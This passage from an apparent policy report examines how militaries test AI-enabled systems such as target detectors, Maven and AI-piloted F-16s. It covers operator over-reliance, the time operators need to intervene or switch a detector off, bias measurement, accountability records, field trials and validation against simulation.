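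Operators who accept 40 per cent of correct boxes and 5 per cent of wrong ones have the same 35-point gap but the opposite problem. They reject most of the detector's correct boxes, which researchers call under-reliance or algorithm aversion. A test report should therefore give both acceptance rates as well as the gap.

The damage from accepting 60 per cent of wrong boxes depends on how many boxes are wrong to begin with. For 1,000 boxes:

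| Detector's precision | Correct boxes accepted | Wrong boxes accepted | Share of accepted boxes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 60 | 7% |
| 31% | about 295 | 414 | 58% |

The second row uses the precision of a detector used where only one object in 100 is a military vehicle. At that precision, the same operators, with the same skill, would forward more wrong boxes than right ones.

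The Department of Defense considers trust properly calibrated when users' reliance on a system matches its performance, but comparing averages can hide misplaced trust. In the first row, the detector is right 90 per cent of the time and the operators accept 91.5 per cent of its boxes. Although these figures nearly match, the operators could still be accepting wrong boxes and rejecting right ones, so testers have to check which boxes they accept.

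Nor do the acceptance rates explain why operators accept wrong boxes. In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 used a two-step procedure, in which people first answer alone, then see the AI's advice and may change their answer. Here is how two crews might reach the same 60 per cent on 100 wrong boxes:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
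|---|---|---|
| Wrong before seeing the box | 40 | 0 |
| Right at first, then persuaded by the box | 20 | 60 |
| Right at first and stayed right | 40 | 40 |
| Share of correct first answers kept | 67% | 40% |

The measure in the last row is called relative self-reliance. Crew A mainly needs practice recognising vehicles, while Crew B needs practice overruling the software. A companion measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right.

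The two-step procedure may make a crew's reliance on the detector look better than it would be in service. Making people think before they accept advice is one of the few measures that improved reliance in the experiments, and asking for their own answer first has much the same effect. If the boxes appear immediately in service, testers should also run some trials that way. Asking operators how much they trust the detector can't replace these trials, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

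There may also be too few wrong boxes to measure how often operators accept them. If the detector is right 95 per cent of the time, 200 boxes will include about ten wrong ones. If operators accept six of those ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their acceptance rate runs from 26 to 88 per cent. Testers could plant more errors, but this might change the behaviour they want to measure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that meets an error every minute will probably be more alert than one that meets an error every hour. Longer trials with more crews are expensive, but they produce more errors without making them more frequent.

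According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the usual test of calibration is to change how trustworthy the tool is and measure whether reliance changes with it. Testers could have the same crew use the detector in clear air and then in fog. If the crew accepts 92 per cent of the boxes in both, its trust doesn't depend on how well the detector works.

*What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card made with Dstl, summarises an argument by the philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks about trust in war. They say that operators can trust a simple tool because it behaves predictably, but that to trust a system that adapts during use, they need to understand its dispositions, much as they would a colleague's. The argument applies less to a detector whose parameters stay fixed between updates, because its past behaviour is a fair guide to what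 it will do in similar conditions.

### Experiments with military users

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with a military sample. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were shown drawings of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who did the same task in 2022.

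In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as age and skill at the task. None of these figures is comparable to the 60 per cent in the drone example, which also counts operators who were wrong from the start.

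The cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials respectively. These figures probably overstate distrust, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The design would produce about 524 easy cadet rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the comparison includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Cadets who were already right in those rounds would be counted as rejecting the advice because they kept their answer. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

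The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing" (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to the civilians. It is sensible to give more weight to a tested system, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate, and soldiers who rely on such a label depend on it being true.

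Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who could have scored 50 by guessing. Their analysis adjusts for that difference, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose and enter a military academy. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as overlooking a vehicle because the detector drew no box. A drone trial should include such vehicles and count how many the operators find unaided.

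The US Air Force has run larger experiments on battle management, called DASH, for a different purpose. In DASH 2, in summer 2025, seven teams built tools to help operators match weapons to targets. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without AI, according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. In DASH 3 that September, people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the US Air Force reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

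Those results are impressive, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) makes clear that the 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiasm of the press release with an official's more measured analysis of DASH 2.

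These figures describe the speed and quality of the plans. A test of human control would give officers all the plans, including the 3 per cent that are not viable, and count how many of the unviable ones they reject. The number of plans also affects human control. If officers are used to checking three plans at a minute each, checking 30 times as many would take an hour and a half, so in practice they would have to let the software choose which plans they see.

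### Time to intervene and switching off

An operator who can recognise a wrong box may still be too slow to stop it. Suppose boxes arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per minute, and the operator can check *μ* per minute on average. If the checking times vary about as much as the gaps between boxes, standard queueing theory gives the average time from a box's appearance to a decision as

1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*) minutes

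An operator who needs eight seconds per box can check 7.5 boxes a minute. If three boxes arrive each minute, the operator decides on each one an average of about 13 seconds after it arrives. If six arrive each minute, the average rises to 40 seconds, although the operator is still idle a fifth of the time. If more than 7.5 arrive each minute, the queue keeps growing.

Suppose the team changes the division of work so that the artillery unit receives every box immediately and waits 30 seconds for a rejection before firing. By the same theory, about 11 per cent of decisions would come too late at three boxes a minute, and about 47 per cent at six. Both designs nominally keep a human in control, but the first delays strikes and the second lets wrong ones through. Testers should therefore report how many decisions miss the deadline as well as the average time.

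American policy also says that forces should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The Department of Defense wants test strategies to assess the means of doing so, but it gives no minimum success rate or maximum time. A realistic trial would make the detector start marking every parked car at a moment the crew doesn't expect. Each step then has its own chance of success, given that the previous ones worked:

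1. The operator notices the fault: 90 per cent.
2. The operator decides to switch the detector off and uses the right control: 95 per cent.
3. The command reaches the drone: 98 per cent.
4. The detector stops and the crew carries on with raw video: 99 per cent.

The whole sequence works 83 per cent of the time. An engineer who tested only the last two steps, by pressing the button on a bench, would report 97 per cent. Tests of the third step should also cover a jammed radio link, because the drone needs a safe default when no command can reach it.

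Testers need 59 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a crew can switch the detector off at least 95 per cent of the time. They can't run all the trials with one crew, because people who have just had one surprise will be looking for the next. They should also count needless shutdowns, since a nervous crew could pass the test by switching the detector off at every odd box.

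The UK Ministry of Defence considers it essential that user training includes edge cases that force crews back to older ways of working, and that it helps users judge how much to trust the system. Instructors could produce useful test data by recording the results, but the ministry sets no measure for this training.

Parts of human control can therefore be graded "tested" in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the binding rules call for evaluation with users, but only if a programme runs trials like these and sets its own pass marks. The division of functions is graded "documented". In NATO, where project owners assess their own work, control is at most "documented", and in India it is only "stated".

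### Explaining a single decision

When the UK Ministry of Defence cannot explain an individual decision by an AI system, it relies on testing because, according to paragraph 60 of JSP 936, "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems".

An officer who has to approve the drone needs to know how often the detector fails and under what conditions, and an explanation of a single detection cannot provide that. Explanations can also lead people to over-rely on AI, which Raees and Papangelis found has often happened. In the studies they summarise, showing similar examples or highlighting influential features, two common types of explanation, had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty. Trained crews may respond differently, since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

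The Department of Defense objects to judging a model by outcomes alone. A model can pass a test by luck or for a bad reason. For example, a detector that recognises tanks by the tracks they leave in mud would do well on every muddy test range but fail on a paved road.

Explanation methods can expose this kind of fault. One of them, LIME, works roughly like this for a picture:

1. Software makes many copies of the picture and hides different patches in each.
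2. The detector scores every copy.
3. The software fits a simple linear model that gives each patch a weight, according to how much the score falls when the patch is hidden.

If the tracks have a weight of 0.6 and the turret 0.05, the team should worry. But the weights describe only the detector's behaviour near this one picture, and the simple model may fit badly. The team can park the tank on tarmac and fly over it to check whether the fault suggested by the explanation is real.

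The objection from accountability is harder to answer with more testing. Suppose an artillery unit fires on a school bus that the detector marked as a military vehicle. Investigators will want to know why the software marked that bus, and knowing that it is right 93 per cent of the time doesn't help them. Lawyers who review the drone before it enters service also need to know what the detector reacts to, so that they can judge whether it can tell civilian vehicles from military ones in places where nobody has tested it.

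Investigators can later work out part of the reason a detector drew a box around a bus. They can run the saved picture through the same version of the detector, cover parts of the bus and see when the box disappears. This might show that the detector reacted to a roof rack. It would not show whether the operator acted reasonably, which depends on what was on the screen and how long the operator had to look at it.

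Investigating an AI system's decisions afterwards depends on recordings. The Department of Defense suggests that diagnostic instruments may be worth keeping in fielded AI systems despite the extra weight and power, and compares them to an aircraft's flight recorder. The British position in paragraph 60 doesn't mention recordings. It is sound for deciding whether to field a system, but a ministry that gives up on explaining decisions in advance should at least keep the recordings it needs to investigate them later.

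Human analysts can't fully explain their judgements either, and they may identify a tank first and invent the reasons afterwards. But a commander can question an analyst, retrain them or hold them responsible, and none of this works in the same way with an AI detector.

The British rules require teams to identify who deals with the system and to work out and document how much each group needs to understand. They only recommend that models be interpretable. The US guidebook recommends testing explanations by measuring their effect on users' decisions and on the mission. For example, testers could give half the crews a map showing which parts of each picture influenced the system. If crews without maps accept correct boxes 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and crews with maps accept 97 per cent of correct boxes and 75 per cent of wrong ones, the maps have reduced the gap to 22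 points. They would have made crews worse at telling correct boxes from wrong ones, even if the crews liked them.

### Bias in a personnel tool and in a detector

Bias in a personnel tool usually means unequal treatment of groups of people. Suppose software recommends soldiers for a leadership course, and the share who are suitable differs between two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
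| Soldiers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable | 300 | 100 |
| Suitable soldiers recommended | 240 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Unsuitable soldiers recommended | 70 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Total recommended | 310 (31%) | 170 (17%) |
| Share of recommended soldiers who are suitable | 77% | 47% |

The tool finds 80 per cent of the suitable soldiers in each group, so it is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means recommending the same share of each group or making recommended soldiers equally likely to be suitable in both groups. It cannot meet all three definitions as long as the groups differ in suitability and it both misses suitable soldiers and recommends unsuitable ones. The ministry has to choose one, which is a policy decision. The figures may also be wrong, because the label "suitable" probably comes from earlier selection boards that had their own biases.

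Software for measuring bias is easy to find. The Department of Defense names Fairlearn, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Google's Fairness Indicators, and warns that each makes assumptions about the data that a skilled analyst has to check. It also notes that bias against groups the data don't identify is especially hard to detect. Bias is also hard to detect when groups are small. Suppose a system finds 90 per cent of the suitable soldiers in one group and 85 per cent in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, testers would need about 680 suitable soldiers in each group, more than many specialist branches contain.

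A vehicle detector's errors can also mainly affect some groups of people. Suppose the detector wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of cars and 2.1 per cent of tractors with trailers. If tractors make up 5 per cent of civilian traffic, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.2 per cent, which might meet the requirement. In a farming district where half the civilian vehicles are tractors, the rate is 1.1 per cent, more than five times the overall rate.

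The measure for a detector is therefore its false-alarm rate for each type of civilian vehicle and each region where the drone will fly. Testers already break results down by condition for fog, and they can use the same method here. They also need pictures of the tractors, buses and pickup trucks that people in those regions drive, which a team interested mainly in tanks may not collect.

Some bias is deliberate. Developers may lower the threshold for detecting rocket launchers, accepting more false alarms because missing a launcher is so dangerous. The UK Ministry of Defence still requires teams to consider the harm from intentional bias and mitigate it as appropriate. For the drone, this could mean a second check on every suspected launcher near a village.

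British teams must analyse their data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias, and must develop monitoring and mitigation where harm may arise. The ministry doesn't specify a measure or a limit, so a team could meet the requirement with a table of false-alarm rates or with several pages of reasoning and no numbers. The American requirement to evaluate whether a system is "equitable" has no metric either. Both countries therefore have teams document bias without requiring them to measure it, although bias is easier to measure than most of the other properties in this group. NATO has no finished standard for bias, and India only states "fairness" as a principle.

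### Names and records

Accountability is the principle that ministries satisfy most directly on paper. British policy requires the governance chain to identify who is responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data, and to have those responsibilities agreed. If the drone moves from reconnaissance to finding targets for artillery, the team must check the lines of responsibility again. Large projects and those with significant ethical risk should also have an ethics manager and a means of independent ethics assurance.

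Traceability also depends on records, such as the American model cards and data cards and the British record of where data came from. British teams must also keep all data that affect the output under version control.

It makes little sense to test whether somebody is responsible. Testers can measure a detector's detection rate, but an organisation assigns responsibility and a court may later dispute it, so there is no error rate to measure. "Documented" is the right grade for responsibility, and a ministry loses nothing by admitting that it has not been tested.

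An auditor could run a drill to test whether the arrangements work. The auditor might pick 20 boxes at random from last month's flights and ask the unit to produce, within a day, the original picture, the software version, the operator's decision and the name of the officer who approved that version for use. If the unit can do this for 17 of them, its records are 85 per cent complete on that small sample. The auditor could also make an unannounced call at night to the officer who is supposed to be able to withdraw the drone, and see how long it takes. The British rule that evidence for the yearly ethics statements must be auditable makes such a drill possible but doesn't require one.

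Holding a named person responsible can also be unfair to that person. Suppose the records show that an operator accepted the box around the school bus. If boxes were arriving at six a minute, and trials had shown that trained operators accept 60 per cent of wrong ones, the operator did what most people would have done. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that an AI system's behaviour is not solely the operator's responsibility. To apply that principle fairly after an accident, investigators would need the results of the operator trials and the names of the people who saw them and still approved the drone.

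## Field trials and their published results

Operators who catch most of the AI's detection errors in a quiet room may catch fewer outdoors. In a field trial, testers give the whole drone to a reconnaissance unit and put another unit on the ground to hide from it. Rain gets on the lens, hills block the radio link, and the operator is cold and has other things to watch.

The opposing force can change the result more than the weather, because it learns. Suppose a drone finds 18 of 20 vehicles on the first day. By the second, the opposing force has noticed that the drone misses vehicles parked against hedges, so it parks more of them there, and the drone finds only nine of 20. The average, about 68 per cent, doesn't show how the drone performs against either an unprepared enemy or an experienced one, so testers should report each day separately.

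Field trials also expose faults nobody thought to look for, in situations such as towing that a laboratory test of navigation software would be unlikely to include. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, discusses a test in which one boat was towing an autonomous boat out to sea. The autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned, and threw the other boat's captain into the water.

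Armed forces use the word "trial" for three kinds of event, so a three-day drone trial could be a test, a demonstration or a data collection. In a test, the team measures performance against a criterion written down beforehand, so the system can fail. For example, the team might fly the drone over 60 hidden vehicles, having agreed to reject it if it finds fewer than 48. A demonstration shows that something can be done at least once, such as finding one tank while generals watch. In a data collection, sensors record scenes for developers to use later. If the team is only filming vehicles for next year's training data, the detector need not be on board.

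### Maven's accuracy

The Maven Smart System, the best-known AI-enabled system in American service, is the main product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The system shows detections on a map alongside other intelligence and helps officers choose a weapon for each target.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Most of the publicly available figures therefore come from journalists. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* covers the project's first weeks, *Point, click, destroy* (2026) is another review of the book, and Nordot carries an article with figures Bloomberg published in 2024.

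| Where | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 2017, after a week of combat trials | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tanks, various kinds of imagery | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | Nordot |
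| Tanks in snow | 30% | Nordot |
| Ukraine | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

None of these figures comes with a sample size, and words like "success" could mean recall, precision or something else. The first two rows could both be true even of the same software, although they look contradictory. If it correctly labels 80 of 100 real objects and also draws 100 boxes around rocks and clouds, it has found 80 per cent of the objects, but 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

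The Ukrainian figure is the most informative because it counts false alarms over a known area. At ten false alarms per square kilometre, a satellite picture covering 100 square kilometres would contain 1,000. If the area held 20 tanks and the software found them all, only about one detection in 50 would be right. People had to sort the detections, and Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Without a count of the false alarms such officers accepted, outsiders can't tell whether the human check worked.

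The drop from 70 to 30 per cent between Afghanistan and the Philippines is good evidence that a test result holds only for its operating domain. The software had learned to detect people against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines the background was green jungle.

Some of the stories in Maven's favour are weaker evidence. In one, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Such speed could save a life, but the team chose this video because a person had been slow, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The story also omits how often Maven would have mistaken other things, such as bushes, for people.

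Those figures describe older models, and newer ones are probably better. More recent public figures mostly measure speed and staffing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In 2026, Maven helped US forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before, according to CSIS.

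These gains are large, but the exercise compared two periods 20 years apart, and radios, computers and weapons also changed in that time. Neither number measures how many targets were correct. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rate to support this.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) disputes the claim that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm, and reports no evidence for it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a version for the monitoring group Airwars, specifies that the analysis covers early use in Somalia. A rise in deaths after Maven was introduced can't prove that Maven caused it, since commanders may also have ordered more strikes or changed the rules for them. But those who claim a benefit bear the burden of proof, and they could meet it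 by publishing how many strikes hit the wrong people with and without Maven.

Finding targets with a drone's small onboard computer appears to be harder still. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the United States is trying to develop, which are meant to fly to a target, identify it and release a weapon on their own. Maven's algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. Occasional recognition is enough for a demonstration, but a test would also have to count the algorithms' failures.

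### Fighters with an AI pilot

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 rebuilt so that software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used it to pit AI agents against a crewed F-16 in dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights in the campaign, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Officials withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security" reasons (Breaking Defense, 2024).

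The fact that the switch went unused is real but limited evidence of safety. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that pilots would have to intervene on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. The software changed by an average of roughly 5,000 lines per flight, so no single version was tested on all 21 flights. The result also doesn't measure how well the AI fights, because a safety pilot intervenes when the aircraft is in danger, not when it is losing.

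Two further campaigns followed in 2026. In February, an agent built by Lockheed Martin flew the X-62A through evasive manoeuvres against simulated missiles. In *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, Stickney relays the company's account that the team compared the agent's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation at more than 100 test points. This comparison comes closer to a test than the dogfights did. In that account, Lockheed reports consistent behaviour but doesn't state how large a difference would have counted as a failure. Because the missiles existed only in software, judging whether a turn would have saved the aircraft also depends on how realistic the missile model is.

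Lockheed trained this agent over billions of simulated missions using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing currently excludes reinforcement learning, so its AI-specific requirements would not apply to a weapon built around such an agent.

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 with an added control kit, with a pilot aboard who can take over by flipping a switch. Several F-16s now have the kit, so testing no longer depends on a single research aircraft. The next phase will involve several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. DARPA published no performance figures. Its programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether it can be trusted in the confusion of war.

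The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, covers weapons closer to service. It arranges results by armed service and then by programme, under titles such as "MQ-25 Stingray". AI is usually one component of a weapon, so readers need to know which weapons contain it before they can find its results. The office, which has lost many of its staff, says testers need more expertise in software integration and data analysis to gather enough data to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems.

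### British trials by land, sea and air

The UK's largest recent event collected data to develop and validate software that detects and recognises targets. The Ministry of Defence's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* (2025) describes five days at Portland Harbour with around 200 people, including American and Australian participants. Ships, ground vehicles, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft recorded visual, infrared and radar data in mission-like scenarios. The announcement gives no pass mark, which is reasonable because developers were still building the software.

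The Royal Navy (2023) supported a similar exercise in the Solent, with 13 vessels, some 130 people and more than 50 cameras and sensors. Staged scenes like these are valuable because the organisers can label the recordings from a log of which boat was where. But five days in one stretch of water include few of the weather conditions a warship meets.

The Royal Navy's side-by-side comparison of suppliers' AI models was closer to a test, although it did not cover complete systems in the field. The Ministry of Defence ran it with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that works on public-sector data problems. The ministry's account omits the number of suppliers and their scores. The AI Model Arena, which grew out of this work, may bring such comparisons closer to field conditions. In the September 2026 drone competition, the ministry offers to improve suppliers'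 models with feedback from live exercises.

*Developing drone technology for future warfare*, from the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes Project VANAHEIM, in which light infantry in Germany and Poland tried out counter-drone equipment in summer 2025 to find out what works in realistic conditions. Thirteen suppliers took part. Dstl calls the evidence valuable but publishes no scores, for the good reason that they would show an enemy which drones get through.

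Three Army units now have Dstl's ANVIL, a computer vision system that soldiers helped develop, so that they can get used to it. The experimental kit that includes ANVIL can learn to identify new targets within 24 hours. That speed would be very useful in a war, but it leaves almost no time for a field trial of each new version.

TORVICE, a trial by Australia, the UK and the United States, tested autonomous vehicles against an opposing force. According to Dstl, British and American vehicles carried out missions such as route reconnaissance while the Australians subjected them to electronic warfare, lasers and attacks on satellite navigation. A good measure for such a trial is the number of missions completed with and without each attack. If vehicles completed 18 of 20 undisturbed missions and 11 of 20 under jamming, a commander would know roughly how much jamming reduces the chance of completing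 a mission.

Militaries can also test AI in multinational exercises. Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* describes a ten-nation air-defence exercise in 2021 in which two British warships demonstrated software that raises alerts and matches weapons to threats. A NATO admiral told Janes in March 2026 that NATO was putting Maven into all its operational headquarters. This is deployment, not a trial, and it will yield error rates only if somebody checks Maven's detections against what was on the ground. India's public accounts of its ETAI framework name no system that has gone through it, so they add no results to compare.

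### Project Zeus and the simulated range

Field trials are expensive, and teams can't produce conditions such as fog on demand. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore wants to generate much of its evidence on a simulated range and check part of it on a real one. Project Zeus tried this at Radnor Range in Wales in October 2023.

The Ministry of Defence explained its reasons in the contract's statement of requirement, *Enduring Autonomy T&E Capability test bed concept demonstration*. Each project was testing its autonomous system in isolation, which seemed to duplicate work and produce inconsistent methods. A permanent shared test bed might fix both problems. Bids could not exceed £2 million, and bidders had to use autonomous aircraft and have access to an active range.

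According to the Ministry of Defence's *Project Zeus*, ten small and medium-sized companies took part in the three-day demonstration. For the reconnaissance drone, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers build a digital copy of the range in layers, such as terrain, weather and satellite navigation signals.
2. They connect existing models of the drone and its sensors to the copy. Zeus used Dstl's own simulation software for this.
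3. They run the drone through many scenarios on the copy, including ones too rare or dangerous to fly.
4. They fly a selection of the same scenarios on the real range and compare the results.

The ministry reports that the companies connected the models quickly and that the simulated range could produce evidence for live trials to validate. By this account, Zeus successfully demonstrated a test method but did not test any drone. The contractor was also to report on the method's costs, strengths and weaknesses, but the ministry's public account lists only successes. It doesn't state how closely the simulated and live results agreed, and the detailed requirement is redacted.

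DSEI Gateway's *Testing the future* (2025) reports that the first phase of the ministry's test reform began with perhaps 50 projects, and that Zeus will be one of about ten in the second phase. The ministry has set aside around £32 million for competitions up to 2030. It also plans a pilot with a high-performance computer that could run thousands of simulations quickly.

### Checking the simulation against the range

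Some conditions can be tested only in simulation. DOT&E says the Joint Simulation Environment, a digital battlefield, made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because it could include a higher density of enemy threats than any open-air range. Dstl's *Virtual testing conducted alongside live activity at AWE* describes a virtual test ground that Dstl ran alongside a two-week Army experiment to provide evidence "beyond the scope" of the live part.

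The results, however, are no more reliable than the models. DOT&E warns in the resources chapter of its latest report that rival powers develop weapons faster than testers can develop validated models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

Flights of the X-62A show why it matters to test simulator-trained AI agents in the air, even on a familiar aircraft. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the early AI flights but some differences from the simulation. The Air Force Research Laboratory quotes an official who considers such flights "critical" for this reason. The team could correct an agent and fly it again within hours.

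To validate a simulation, testers should write down its prediction before they fly. A few flights can show that a simulation is wrong much more easily than they can confirm that it is right. Suppose the simulation predicts that a drone will find 80 per cent of vehicles in rain, and the drone finds 18 in 30 independent live trials. If the prediction were right, a result that low or lower would occur only about 1 per cent of the time, so the simulated rain is probably too easy. If the drone finds 22, the result is consistent with the prediction, but also with any true rate from about 54 to 88 per cent.

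Live and simulated results can then be combined. Suppose the drone finds the vehicle in 80 per cent of 10,000 simulated scenarios, which cover a full year's weather. It also finds 32 of 40 vehicles on the real range, which is 80 per cent again. The agreement looks reassuring, but the team happened to fly in good weather. When it recreates those 40 flights in the simulator, the simulated drone finds 36, or 90 per cent. The simulator is therefore 10 percentage points too optimistic on the flights where the team can check it, and the better estimate for the whole year is

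80 + (80 − 90) = 70 per cent

If the simulated and real results differed on six of the 40 flights, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The 10,000 simulated runs do little to reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 real flights. The estimate also assumes that the simulator overstates performance by the same amount in weather the team never flew in. The only way to address this is to spread the live flights over as many conditions as possible, including some bad ones.

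DOT&E asks for this kind of statistical comparison between predictions and physical tests, and wants testers to repeat it continuously. A simulation that once matched the drone may no longer match it after a software update.

### From acceptance to continuous evaluation

The UK Ministry of Defence wants to change the purpose of testing as well as the methods. Traditionally, a system goes through trials once, near the end of development, and the ministry then accepts or rejects it. *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a ministry reform plan updated in January 2026, proposes evaluating systems throughout their lives, from the first design decisions to use on operations. The ministry describes this as moving "from testing performance to coaching it".

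It gives several reasons why the old approach to testing is becoming unworkable. Satellites now watch test ranges persistently, British ranges cannot easily reproduce the jamming of a modern battlefield, and live tests of many connected systems cost too much to be routine. Highly automated systems may also need updates within minutes or hours, so the results of a single acceptance trial would soon apply only to software no longer in use.

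The ministry plans to combine evidence from simulation, dedicated ranges, and systems in use on exercises or operations. It considers the last source underused. A drone on exercise already records video, but that video alone cannot show which vehicles the detector missed. The ministry therefore wants to pair such recordings with data from mobile test equipment, which could independently measure where the vehicles were.

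American officials are moving the same way. DOT&E wants to greatly reduce or eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational tests. GAO made 13 recommendations to bring the Defense Department's test policies closer to leading practice, such as using digital models in repeated tests. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

Continuous evaluation suits software that changes every month, and it would catch many faults while they are still easy to fix. But it risks leaving nobody to fail the system, since a tester who has spent a year helping developers improve a detector may find it hard to reject the result. The British ministry still counts checking requirements as an important use of testing, but thinks it "increasingly doesn't need to be a segregated gateway activity". The ministry doesn't explain in its plan who would stop a bad version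 if there were no separate test to pass.

The ministry's data policy aims to make test data easy to find, share and reuse, which would spare many teams from repeating the same flights. But if every developer can use all the data, none of it can serve as an independent test set. The ministry could have a separate team withhold some recordings, test each major version of a system on them, and block any version that scores below a threshold set in advance.

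## Approval of aircraft and weapons that contain AI

A military aircraft can't enter service until an airworthiness authority accepts the evidence that it is safe to fly. Engineers developed the requirements for this evidence around hand-written software, so they don't transfer easily to a learned model. In the United States, most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior Pentagon officials.

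### How ordinary flight software gets approved

The usual standard for flight software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers first ask what would happen if the software failed. Software gets the strictest level, A, which has 71 objectives, if its failure could destroy the aircraft, and level E, which has none, if its failure would not affect safety.

Much of the evidence concerns the chain from requirements to code and tests that JSP 936 also describes. For example, a warning might have to sound when an aircraft is low, is descending and has its wheels up. At level A, testers must show that each of these three conditions affects the result on its own. Four tests are enough: one in which all three are true, and three in which only one is false, a different one each time. If some code never runs in any test, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements,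 and engineers have to find out which.

Civil rules for large aircraft allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests alone could not show that an aircraft meets this limit. To be 95 per cent confident, testers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Approval therefore depends on how engineers built the software as well as on how it performed.

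A neural network can pass the coverage check without justifying this confidence. Its code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions in each layer, so processing a few pictures runs nearly every line and coverage comes out close to 100 per cent. But the network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and nobody can trace a single parameter to a requirement or identify the ones that cause unwanted behaviour.

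### The British notice on AI in aircraft

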